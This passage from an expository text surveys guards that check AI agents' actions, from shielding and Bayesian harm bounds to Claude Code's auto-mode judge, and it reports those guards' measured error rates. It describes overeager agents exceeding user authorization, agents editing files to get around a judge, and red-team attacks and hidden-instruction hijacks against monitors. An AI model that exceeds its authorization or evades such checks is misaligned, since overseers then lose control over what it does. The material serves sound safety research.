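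Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without any grid. They gave it four abstract actions and let each have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision or the robot in a collision. That makes 65,536 cases. Across all of them, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action.

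This proof covers how the engine ranks its predictions, so it would hold even if every prediction were wrong. If the simulator misjudged the human's direction, the engine could choose a fatal action when a harmless one was available and still follow the proved rule. Arkin's governor likewise depended on true statements. Showing that an action is harmless would also require showing that the model of the world is accurate.

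Dennis and colleagues list further limits. The engine treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, which they consider too simple for many situations, especially where robots in the home face competing demands of privacy and reporting. The therapy assistant faces the same conflict. The engine also simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect when a harmless step leads to a position where every later option is bad.

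### A guard that proposes actions of its own

A guard that can only reject actions is of little use if the agent never proposes an acceptable one. In the e-puck trials, the engine could consider every relevant move because the arena was small. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues instead let the guard generate alternatives only when needed.

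The design by Bremner and colleagues first simulates the tasks that the robot's controller suggests. If all of them leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three more. In each of these, the robot meets the human on her path, either at the earliest point it can reach in time or at one of two points further along. A decision module then ranks all the tasks by Asimov's laws, which put human safety first, obedience to humans second and the robot's own safety third. The researchers chose these laws because they are simple and well known, and claim no special status for them.

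The researchers tested the design on two humanoid robots, one of which stood in for the human. When the "human" walked towards a dangerous object, the other robot intercepted it and then went on to its own goal. Even when the "human" had ordered the other robot to walk to the dangerous object, that robot intercepted the "human" first and carried out the order afterwards. The paper reports one trial for each of five set-ups and describes each trial as representative of several, so it shows that the design can work but not how often it does.

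A planner of this kind could have given the therapy assistant alternatives to doing nothing, but someone would have to design it for that purpose. Bremner and colleagues admit that their planner, which only places the robot in a person's way, does not generalize well.

They also model-checked the decision module. Proving each of Asimov's laws took less than a minute with two candidate tasks, but with three they gave up after a week. They finished the three-task proofs only after assuming that comparisons between tasks were transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). Each proof then took about three days and covered 1.7 million states. In the rescue trials, the module compared five tasks.

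The assumption also mattered because, without it, the model checker quickly found a case in which the comparisons formed a cycle, so the module selected no task. That would be a serious failure for a robot that is supposed to prevent an accident. Bremner and colleagues argue informally that their actual comparisons are consistent. They claim to prove only that the robot acts for the right reasons given the information it has, not that it does the right thing in an unpredictable world.

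### Shielding

*Shielding* addresses the problem of harmless steps that lead to bad positions. It constructs a guard automatically from two inputs. One is a constraint in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". The other is a model that states, for every situation, where each action could lead. For a safety property, the construction works backwards from failure:

1. Mark every state that violates the constraint as unsafe.
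2. Mark a state as unsafe if every available action could lead from it to an unsafe state.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to mark.

The shield blocks any action that could lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. If the model is accurate and the agent starts in a safe state, the agent can always choose a permitted action and avoid a violation.

As an invented example, suppose the duty to report danger has a deadline, and the assistant must finish reporting within three rounds. In each round it can either chat with the patient or work on the emergency call, which takes two rounds.

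If no rounds are left and the assistant has not reported, it has violated the constraint. One round before the deadline is unsafe too, because there is no longer time for a call. With two rounds left, the assistant can still call, but chatting would take it to the unsafe state. The shield therefore contains these rules:

| Rounds left, no call started | Chat | Start the call |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | allowed | allowed |
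| 2 | blocked | allowed |
| 1 | too late | too late |

With two rounds left, chatting does not yet break the constraint, but the assistant could then no longer meet the deadline. A guard that checked only the next state would allow the chat. The shield blocks it while the assistant still has time to call.

A probabilistic shield can account for calls that sometimes fail. It uses a model with probabilities and blocks an action if the chance of a violation would exceed a threshold even with the best choices afterwards. Suppose a call takes one round and gets through nine times in ten, and the threshold is 1%. With three rounds left, chatting leaves time for two calls, which both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the shield allows chatting. With two rounds left, chatting leaves time for only one call and a 10% chance of failure, so the shield blocks chatting and the agent must call.

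If that call fails, one round remains, and another call still has a 10% chance of failing. A strict threshold would block this call and every other action, which would make failure certain. The shield therefore needs an extra rule for such cases, such as allowing the least risky action.

The calculation also treats the two calls as independent. If the first fails because the assistant has lost its connection, the second will fail too, and the real risk is far above 1%. The shield's guarantee applies only to the model, and since nobody has an accurate model of a patient in crisis, the guarantee may not hold in practice.

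### Bounding the risk when the true model is unknown

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare their approach with the probabilistic shielding of Jansen and colleagues (2020), but do not assume that the true model is known. They start from a set of theories about the world, one of which is true, and use observed data to calculate the probability of each. The guard then needs an upper limit on the chance of harm under the true theory, even though that theory has not been identified.

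A committee of wise people who hold different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence, illustrates the idea. Averaging their estimates of harm is risky because the member who is right may be in the minority. Taking the most pessimistic estimate is safe but may block almost every action. The proposed solution weights each theory's pessimism by its probability.

Write *P*(τ | *D*) for the probability of theory τ given the data *D*, and *h*(τ) for the chance that the proposed action causes harm if τ is true. The *cautious theory* τ̃ is the one with the largest product *P*(τ | *D*) · *h*(τ). If τ* is the true theory, then with enough data

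*h*(τ*) ≤ *h*(τ̃).

The choice of τ̃ ensures that *P*(τ* | *D*) · *h*(τ*) is at most *P*(τ̃ | *D*) · *h*(τ̃). Once there is enough data, no theory is more probable than the true one, so *P*(τ̃ | *D*) is at most *P*(τ* | *D*). Replacing *P*(τ̃ | *D*) with *P*(τ* | *D*) in the first inequality and dividing both sides by *P*(τ* | *D*) gives the result, *h*(τ*) ≤ *h*(τ̃). The guard can therefore block an action whenever *h*(τ̃) is above its threshold.

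Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant proposes to call a local crisis team, and that there are three theories about the team.

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team responds quickly | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| The team is often busy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| The number is out of date | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The cautious theory is that the team is often busy, so the guard assumes a 50% chance of harm. If the team responds quickly, the true risk is 10% and the bound holds, but a guard with a threshold of 20% would wrongly block the action. If the number is out of date, the true risk is 90% and the bound fails. By the theorem, enough data would eventually make the true theory the most probable one and so repair the bound, but the guard cannot tell from the theorem whether it has enough data yet.

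The result rests on several assumptions:

- The true theory is in the set and has a prior probability above zero.
- The set is countable, and all its theories make different predictions about the data.
- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The guard can calculate the probabilities of the theories, or at least approximate them well.

The assumption of independence fits an agent badly, because what a patient writes next depends on what the assistant has just told him. Bengio and colleagues also derive a bound for data of this kind, but it holds only with a certain probability, and tightening it generally lowers that probability. They leave open how to produce the data about harm that the guard would learn from. They also point out that an agent might seek out situations where harm occurs but the guard's records show none.

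*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops this into a guard for AI agents. It proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own, to check the actions of other systems. The Scientist AI would raise a warning, which could block the action, if the chance of harm passed a threshold or if the action looked harmful under any reasonable interpretation of the safety rules.

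As in the shielding example, a fixed threshold is a problem here because every option may exceed it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead compares giving a prediction with saying nothing. Its guardrail withholds the prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of harm and the chance of no harm. In the park example, this comparison would favour calling for help. If silence carries a 50% risk of harm and a call 10%, the call lowers the log-odds by about 2.2 and the guardrail allows it, whereas a fixed threshold of 5% would block it.

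Comparing an action with silence is a weak test when silence is very dangerous, because any action that is even slightly less dangerous will pass. According to the paper, the threshold needs a separate analysis when abstaining is itself risky, and an agent needs a cautious default action.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests giving a range of probabilities when the evidence does not support a single number. A guard that checks the upper end of the range can then go ahead, abstain or defer. For example, it might let an action run if even the highest estimate is acceptable, and refer it to a person if only the lowest is. This would distinguish actions that are probably dangerous from those about which too little is known.

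### Guardrails that learn to look ahead

Shields and consequence engines need a model that somebody has written down, and agents that work with text rarely have one. Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a guard called ReGuard in a simulator (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI). ReGuard is a small language model that reads a description of the situation, estimates whether a proposed action still leaves a way to avoid failure, and replaces the action if it does not.

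The method comes from control theory. A *margin* ℓ measures how far the current state is from failure, such as the money left in a shopper's budget. The value of a situation *z* is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to stay safe:

*V*(*z*) = max over policies π of (min over times *t* of ℓ(*s*ₜ))

If *V*(*z*) is negative, failure is unavoidable. A negative value serves the same purpose as the unsafe marks in shielding, but ReGuard learns an approximation of *V* by trial and error, so it comes with no proof.

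In the main experiment, a language model steered a simulated car between obstacles using only text descriptions. Pandya and colleagues first compared different guards' recovery policies, which choose the safe alternatives. ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8%. The best competitor without access to the simulator's true state reached the goal in 44.4% of runs and failed in 55.6%. A guard with that access reached the goal in 85.2%.

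ReGuard almost never blocked an action from which recovery was possible. Its false passes were more worrying, because it flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery attempt would fail. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates its ability to recover.

They also placed it in front of three other language models and compared it with Llama Guard, a safety classifier they had retrained for driving. The classifier led to the fewest crashes, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it refused an action, and a moving car cannot stop like that. Giving it a recovery policy helped little. It had learned to recognize actions that fail immediately, so it often intervened when the crash was already unavoidable.

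Another experiment is closer to therapy, because ReGuard could influence events only by talking. A language model played a human driver, and ReGuard gave advice when it predicted danger. The driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, it fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. In both cases the researchers had told ReGuard which way to steer, so the experiment tested its ability to persuade the driver, not its ability to find the right action.

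Training a guard this way requires a simulator that reliably detects failures, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many fields do not have one. A driving simulator can show whether a car hits an obstacle, but no comparable simulator can show whether a depressed patient would be safer after a particular message. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) think that simulating the flow of information might reveal privacy risks on social media, but is unlikely to be enough for small groups such as families and health workers. A simulator can track where a message goes, but what a patient's sister infers from it depends on what she already knows about her brother.

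## Using a language model as the judge, and measuring its errors

A language model can judge a proposed action, such as sending a message, without a simulator. It reads the action, some of the conversation that led to it and a written policy, then decides whether to allow it. It can apply descriptions such as "reveals where the patient is", which a parser cannot check. But its verdicts come with no proof that they are correct, so its developers have to test how often it is wrong.

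Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a well-documented guard of this kind. The agent runs shell commands and edits files, and it used to ask the user before each risky step. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a second model decides whether to allow those steps. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. The second model mostly checks authorization, meaning whether the user has agreed to what the agent is about to do. This is narrower than moral permissibility, but the model still has to judge whether a specific operation fits a description in words.

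### What the judge receives

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions never reach the judge. Reading and searching files is always allowed, and so is editing files inside the project, since the user can review those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the judge.

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else:

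- The agent's own messages, because the agent might argue for its action, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it.
- The results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions.

In Anthropic's tests of other combinations, including the removed text made the judge less accurate on a set of overeager actions, possibly because a shorter record is easier to read. Given only the tool calls, the judge let the fewest bad actions through but also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

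A judge that cannot see tool results cannot determine whether the agent looked up or invented a detail the user never mentioned, such as the job name "abc123" in a proposal to cancel that job. The same problem would arise if a therapy assistant gave the telephone number of a crisis team.

Other designs give the judge more information. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026), built for agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, also receives the current state of that interface. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, sends a reviewing agent the planned action and recent context, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Anthropic has since given its own judge more facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether code is about to go to a public or a private repository (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

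### The written policy

Auto mode's policy is a long prompt with a fixed part and three parts users can edit. The fixed part explains how to work out what an action would really do and how to recognize the user's consent. The editable parts list the systems the judge should trust, more than twenty kinds of action to block, and exceptions.

The consent rule treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user approves it, so "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole batch of them. A rule like this would work badly in the second park scenario, where the patient asks the assistant not to intervene. The user has not authorized an emergency call, so the judge would block it unless the policy contained an exception for reporting danger.

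The wording of each rule also greatly affects the judge's accuracy. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models on 2,643 invented tool calls that he had labelled against 28 rules, such as "permanently deletes data". The models first received a one-sentence definition of each rule, and then the same definitions with examples and counterexamples. With the examples, all 23 models in the comparison caught more violations, with gains of 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. For one of them, Jev 1.14, the share of violations caught rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

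The first interruption figure is high because the judge checked each action against 23 rules, and one false alarm was enough to interrupt the action. With definitions alone, Jev raised a false alarm in only 2.5% of the rule checks that should have come out clean. A moral policy with many separate rules would have the same problem.

Beno's company sells a policy engine for programming agents, and his test favoured the longer rules. Language models labelled the cases using a detailed rulebook, and the models that wrote the examples also had that rulebook. The examples therefore showed the judges what the labellers counted as a violation. A policy is supposed to do this, but someone must first decide what counts. The examples did more than supply words to match, since the strongest models caught almost as many violations when general descriptions replaced the names of commands and tools.

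### A fast stage and a slow one

Careful reasoning about every action would be slow and expensive, so auto mode's judge works in two stages. In the first, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and answers only "yes" to block or "no" to allow. A "no" lets the action run. After a "yes", the model receives the same prompt with a new final instruction to reason before deciding.

Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions:

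- 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, to measure false blocks.
- 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. An employee had refused these actions or somebody had flagged them afterwards.
- 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to places where it should not go.

| | False blocks, real calls | False passes, overeager actions | False passes, synthetic data theft |
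|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release actions that the first stage flagged but cannot block any others, so it reduces false blocks but increases false passes. It released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had stopped and about 11% of the overeager ones.

In most of the false passes that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, if a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), the judge might treat this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the judge's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

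*StepGuard* (2026), which trained a guard to check individual tool calls, also found that authorization was difficult to judge, though its guard often made the opposite mistake. Many of its 307 false blocks occurred because the guard gave too much weight to a sensitive tool or a suspicious context and too little to whether the user had authorized the action. Its 268 false passes were more varied, and catching them often required connecting several steps.

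Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, of which the judge missed nine, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 9% to 30%. The estimate of the false-block rate is much more precise, at roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. The 52 cases also include only overeager actions that somebody noticed. Those that nobody noticed are probably harder for a judge to recognize too, so the true miss rate could be higher than this sample suggests.

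### When violations are rare

A false-block rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but if violations are rare, most of the actions that the judge blocks may still be harmless, as with Althoubi's shell commands. Let *p* be the share of proposed actions that violate the constraint, *m* the share of violations that the judge misses, and *f* the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. The share of blocks that are correct is then

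*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

With Anthropic's rates of *m* = 17% and *f* = 0.4%, 10,000 proposed actions would give these results:

| Violations among 10,000 actions | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | False passes | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 2 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 17 | 68% |

If 10 actions in 10,000 are bad, the judge correctly blocks about 8 and wrongly blocks about 40. The first stage alone would correctly block about 9 and wrongly block about 850, so the second stage is useful even though it lets more violations through. The uncertainty about *m* has little effect on these results, since the judge would correctly block between 7 and 9 of the 10 for any *m* between 9% and 30%.

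The harm from the 40 wrong blocks depends on the agent. Claude Code usually finds another way to do the job, so a wrong block means it has to make one more attempt. Wrongly blocking a therapy assistant's emergency call could delay help for the patient by several minutes.

The number of blocks is therefore poor evidence of how well a guard works. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, reports that about 10% of one customer team's sessions contained a block, and treats this as evidence that the judge is effective. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, assuming the errors are independent. The team could have seen the same figure even if its agents had never proposed a bad action. Approval rates have the same problem. OpenAI reports that the reviewer in Codex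 approves around 99% of the actions it receives. An accurate reviewer would do this if 99% of the actions were acceptable, but if only 90% were, the reviewer would be approving many that it should block.

### Later tests of auto mode

Other sets of actions have produced very different error rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authorization.

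Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which the judge never receives. When the usual command for cleaning something up was unavailable, agents often edited a file to the same effect. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked was meant to rule out such ways to avoid the check. The judge also did badly on the 160 actions it did receive, missing 70.3% of the violations and blocking 31.9% of the acceptable actions.

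Ji and colleagues deliberately made their tasks ambiguous, and they say their results do not contradict Anthropic's. But a patient in crisis is likely to be at least as unclear about what he wants as a programmer tidying up files. Anyone who wants to use a judge to screen a therapy assistant's actions would have to measure the judge's errors on therapy conversations.

Anthropic published further tests in August 2026, and these look much better for auto mode:

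- In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one approval prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers refused 13.6%.
- Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past the judge. Anthropic then improved the judge, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The judge also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.
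- Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. With manual approval the figure was 6.3%.
- In 720 attempts to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the material it was reading, none succeeded in auto mode.

The study with testers is the strongest evidence that auto mode improves on the approval prompts it replaced, because both were tested on the same commands. But those commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% does not show how the judge handles cases where it is unclear whether the user consented. The comparison of flagged sessions is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work.

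We can learn little about the judge from the hijacking result, since only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode. In the same evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model with full access to the computer, and 5.83% succeeded with automatic review. The reviewer may not account for all of this larger drop. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reviewer only checks actions that would take the agent outside a restricted part of the computer, and the restriction itself may have stopped some attacks.

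Attackers can deceive model judges deliberately, so an error rate measured on ordinary work says little about how a judge will perform against them.

### Combining a model with explicit rules

A judge that reads the whole policy at once may overlook some of it. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, found that GPT-4o, prompted in this way, identified only 31.5% of the rules that an agent had violated. Their own guard breaks the task into smaller ones:

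1. Before deployment, a language model extracts rules from policy documents, translates them into temporal logic and groups them by the type of action they concern.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the guard retrieves the rules for that type.
3. Language models and other tools decide whether each statement in those rules is true, for example by searching the agent's history.
4. A program checks the rules, and the guard combines the results into a verdict.

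The last step weights the extracted rules, because some may be wrong or less important than others. Each rule *r* has a weight θᵣ, and the guard gives each course of action a score proportional to exp(Σ θᵣ), where the sum is over the rules that the course of action satisfies. The guard allows an action if the difference between the scores for carrying it out and not carrying it out reaches a threshold.

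Suppose, with invented weights, that protecting the patient's location has weight 1 and reporting danger has weight 2. An emergency call satisfies only the reporting rule and scores *e*², or about 7.4. Not calling satisfies only the privacy rule and scores *e*, or about 2.7. Scaled to add up to 1, the scores are 0.73 and 0.27, so the guard would allow the call if the threshold were zero. ShieldAgent learns its weights from actions labelled safe or unsafe, so the moral judgment comes from the labels.

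On a benchmark of about 3,000 web-browsing records, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the violated rules and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe records. Its overall accuracy was about 91%, compared with about 75% for GPT-4o with the full policy. Each check took more than 30 seconds, while GPT-4o took six or seven. Guards that work through several steps are generally slow. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that AGrail, another such guard, took about eight times as long per check as a single guard model.

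The results were less impressive when ShieldAgent supervised an agent at work. On GitLab, a website for managing code, the share of successfully completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half still broke a rule.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) avoids most of the need for a model to judge actions at run time by using rules that take milliseconds to check. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. One rule for a household robot applies whenever the robot is about to pour a liquid, and stops it unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet.

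With hand-written rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in a test covering ten kinds of hazard, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the result shows that AgentSpec can express suitable rules once somebody knows the danger. They also had OpenAI's o1 language model write rules for the robot from a few examples. These rules were right in 95.56% of the cases they flagged but caught only 70.96% of the hazards. When a model writes rules, a person can at least read and correct its judgment before any action depends on it.

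### Do models judge consistently?

These benchmarks test whether a judge applies a given policy, so a good score does not show that it would judge moral questions well without one. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared language models with people on moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (PNAS, 2025). The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

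A judge that leans towards "no" could make a guard block too much or too little, depending on how the question is worded. The judge would tend to stop a call when asked "May the assistant call the emergency service?" and let it through when asked "Should this call be blocked?" Auto mode's first stage uses the second form, so a lean towards "no" would cause false passes there, although the instruction to err on the side of blocking works against it. The dilemmas were not permission checks, so the effect may be smaller or absent in a guard. A developer could test for it by asking about the same actions in both forms, and could make the guard abstain when the answers conflict.

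The preference for inaction is harder to correct by rewording. *CogBias* (2026) defines *omission bias* as a tendency to judge harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful actions. A judge with this bias would be too ready to block an emergency call, because any harm after the block would result from an omission. A test for this bias has to separate it from the effect of wording, which *OMIT the Action* (2026) sets out to do. Even an unbiased judge would not have helped in the first park scenario if it reviewed only tool calls, as in auto mode, because the assistant proposed to do nothing and there would have been no tool call to review.

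Models can be consistent on the narrower question of whether the evidence shows that an operation is authorized. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guards by giving them the same operation with different evidence about its authorization. A refund, for example, might be allowed while an employee's authority is active and forbidden after somebody withdraws it. A guard that just associates refunds with danger gets half of these cases wrong. Two of the guards, one of them using Qwen3.5-27B, were right on all 160 cases. The evidence in these cases stated who had authorized what, whereas auto mode's judge often has to infer consent from a vague request.

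The required form of the answer also changed the verdicts. Jing and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, as the guard and required it to give its findings and evidence along with its decision. The software often could not read the model's output, and blocked the operation when that happened. In one run, the guard stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of them only because the output was unreadable, and it let through only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. After the researchers forced the output into a fixed format, the guard still stopped every forbidden operation and let through 71 permitted ones.

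### When the judge and the agent share errors

A judge model is most useful when it does not make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent misreads a vague request and proposes a bad action in 1% of cases. If the judge misses 17% of bad actions regardless of why the agent proposed them, it will wrongly approve a bad action in 0.17% of all cases. If the judge misreads the same requests in the same way, that figure could be close to 1%.

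In auto mode, the judge and the agent could be the same model. The judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* lists that model among those users could choose for the agent. Withholding the agent's messages prevents the agent from persuading the judge, but both may still have learned the same idea of what "clean up" permits. The judge's second stage is not an independent check on the first either, because it uses the same model and almost the same prompt.

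Shared errors may be one reason auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions but only 5.7% of synthetic data thefts. An agent had chosen each overeager action as a reasonable step, so a similar model acting as judge could easily approve it. The overeager actions may also simply have been less obvious. Testing judges from different model families on the same 52 actions would help distinguish these explanations.

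Adding a different model as a reviewer can block more permitted requests. Jing and colleagues combined reviewers so that an operation ran only if all of them allowed it. On 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control policies, Qwen3.5-27B alone wrongly approved one. Adding GPT-OSS Safeguard, a guard model from OpenAI, prevented that error but also blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had allowed.

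Different models can also fail together when they lack the same information. Beno cut 20 very long actions to their opening portion before passing them to the judges. Ten models that had caught every violation in the full versions each caught 65.2% after the cuts. Replacing one of these models with another would not have helped, because they all needed the missing text.

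## What counts as disclosing protected data

A judge needs a definition of disclosure before it can rule on whether a message discloses the patient's location. The several definitions in use all cover a message that gives a stranger the patient's address, but they give different results for a one-word answer, an unanswered question and a call to an ambulance.

### Sending the words

The simplest definition is that an action discloses a fact if it sends a message containing that fact. When the patient is on his way to the park, a guard could search every outgoing message for the park's name, address and coordinates. This check is fast and exact, like Althoubi's checks on shell commands, and would catch an agent that pastes the location into the wrong e-mail.

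It misses many ordinary ways of learning a fact. Suppose the patient has a sister who is not supposed to find out where he is. She could learn it from the assistant in any of these ways:

- Paraphrase: the assistant tells her that he is "by the duck pond where you two used to play".
- Confirmation: she asks whether he is at the park, and the assistant answers "yes".
- Denial: she knows that at this hour he is always at home, at work or in the park, and the assistant tells her that he is neither at home nor at work.
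- Silence: the assistant has sent her a short message every evening for months, but tonight it sends nothing because he is at the park.

A search for words also produces false alarms. It would flag a message telling the patient himself how long the walk to the park takes, because it names the park, even though he already knows where he is going.

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) describes three ways agents leak information. An agent may send the protected fact itself, or more detail than the task needs. It may share information with too wide an audience, for instance through a calendar entry or a group thread. Or it may leave the fact out but supply enough context for the recipient to deduce it. In one trial, a meeting agenda listed procedural deviations and "remediation actions", from which a manager could deduce that he was the subject of a confidential audit. The agenda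 never mentioned an audit, so a search for that word would have missed the leak.

To test agents, Staab and colleagues give each sensitive fact *f* an *allow-set* *A*(*f*) of people who may know it. An agent fails if it discloses *f* to anyone outside *A*(*f*). This improves on searching for words because it takes the recipient into account. But whether someone may know a fact often depends on why they are being told, and the allow-set doesn't record that.

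### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the context the information came from, and violates privacy if it does not. On this view, called *contextual integrity*, privacy does not require secrecy. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes contextual integrity as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

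The theory describes each flow by five parameters. Four of them are the sender, the recipient, the data subject (the person the information is about) and the type of information. The fifth, the *transmission principle*, is the condition under which the information passes, such as "with the subject's consent", "in confidence" or "as the law requires". Here are two flows that the therapy assistant could start:

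| Parameter | Telling the ambulance service | Telling his employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | the assistant | the assistant |
| Recipient | an emergency dispatcher | his manager |
| Data subject | the patient | the patient |
| Information type | where he is now | where he is now |
| Transmission principle | for a rescue, and for nothing else | none that he or the law has accepted |

The words sent could be identical in both cases. Most people would accept the first flow and object to the second, because therapy has a norm of confidentiality with an exception for serious danger, and that exception does not extend to employers.

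Changing only the transmission principle can reverse either verdict. If the patient had asked the assistant to tell his manager that he would be in the park all afternoon, doing so would be appropriate. If the ambulance service wanted the location of every patient for a marketing study, giving it the same information would be inappropriate. The repair suggested earlier for GRACE's privacy rule, Protect(location, recipient), should therefore also include a parameter for the purpose or condition of the transfer.

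The type of information matters too, even between people who may share a great deal. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a physician who may tell other doctors a patient's symptoms or family history to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name. Similarly, a dispatcher needs to know where the patient is and that he is in danger, but not what he said about his marriage last month.

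Under contextual integrity, the patient can still have privacy in a public park, where anyone walking past can see him. Nissenbaum argues that public surveillance can violate privacy because the information people reveal in one setting is subject to that setting's norms. The fact that strangers on a bench may notice the patient therefore does not entitle the assistant to tell his manager.

The theory depends on existing norms. Therapists have long-standing rules about confidentiality, but people have had little time to develop them for software that talks to patients and can make phone calls. A developer can borrow the therapists' rules, but has to decide whether patients who accept that a therapist may call an ambulance also accept a program doing so.

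Applying the norms can also be hard when data has no obvious meaning. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses the example of bare GPS coordinates. A guard should classify them as a location, since anybody with a map can turn them into the name of a park. If the guard exempted them from the norms because they appear meaningless, an agent could disclose the patient's location.

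Even with complete norms, a guard still has to determine whether information has flowed. Contextual integrity can explain why the sister should not learn the location, but not whether a missing message reveals it to her.

### Comparing two runs

In computer science, *noninterference* is a strict test for whether information flows from one place to another. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models*. In the summary by SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what is later visible to the second.

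The original definition concerns a computer whose users have high or low security clearances. It requires that deleting every command given by the high users would leave the low users' view unchanged. For a single secret, a closely related version is easier to use. Let *s* be the secret, *x* everything else the assistant receives, and *O*ᵣ(*s*, *x*) everything that recipient *r* observes, including when messages arrive and whether they arrive at all. Noninterference then requires that

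*O*ᵣ(*s*, *x*) = *O*ᵣ(*s*′, *x*)  for all *s*, *s*′ and *x*.

The equation compares two runs that differ only in the value of the secret. If the recipient would see the same thing in both runs, whatever the two values are, then she does not learn the secret from what she sees.

Suppose the secret is one bit, *h*, which is 1 if the patient is at the park and 0 if he is not. The assistant might follow any of four policies towards the sister:

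| Policy | She sees if *h* = 0 | She sees if *h* = 1 | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write "Today's session is over" every evening | the message | the message | holds |
| Never write | nothing | nothing | holds |
| Write only when he is not at the park | the message | nothing | fails |
| Write "He is at the park" every evening | the message | the message | holds |

The third policy fails even though the assistant never mentions a place. The fourth satisfies the equation because the message is the same wherever he is, even though a word search would flag it every evening. If the sister does not know that the assistant writes this every evening, she may believe it, and sometimes she will be right. Noninterference tests whether the message depends on the secret, not what she believes.

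### Why one run is not enough

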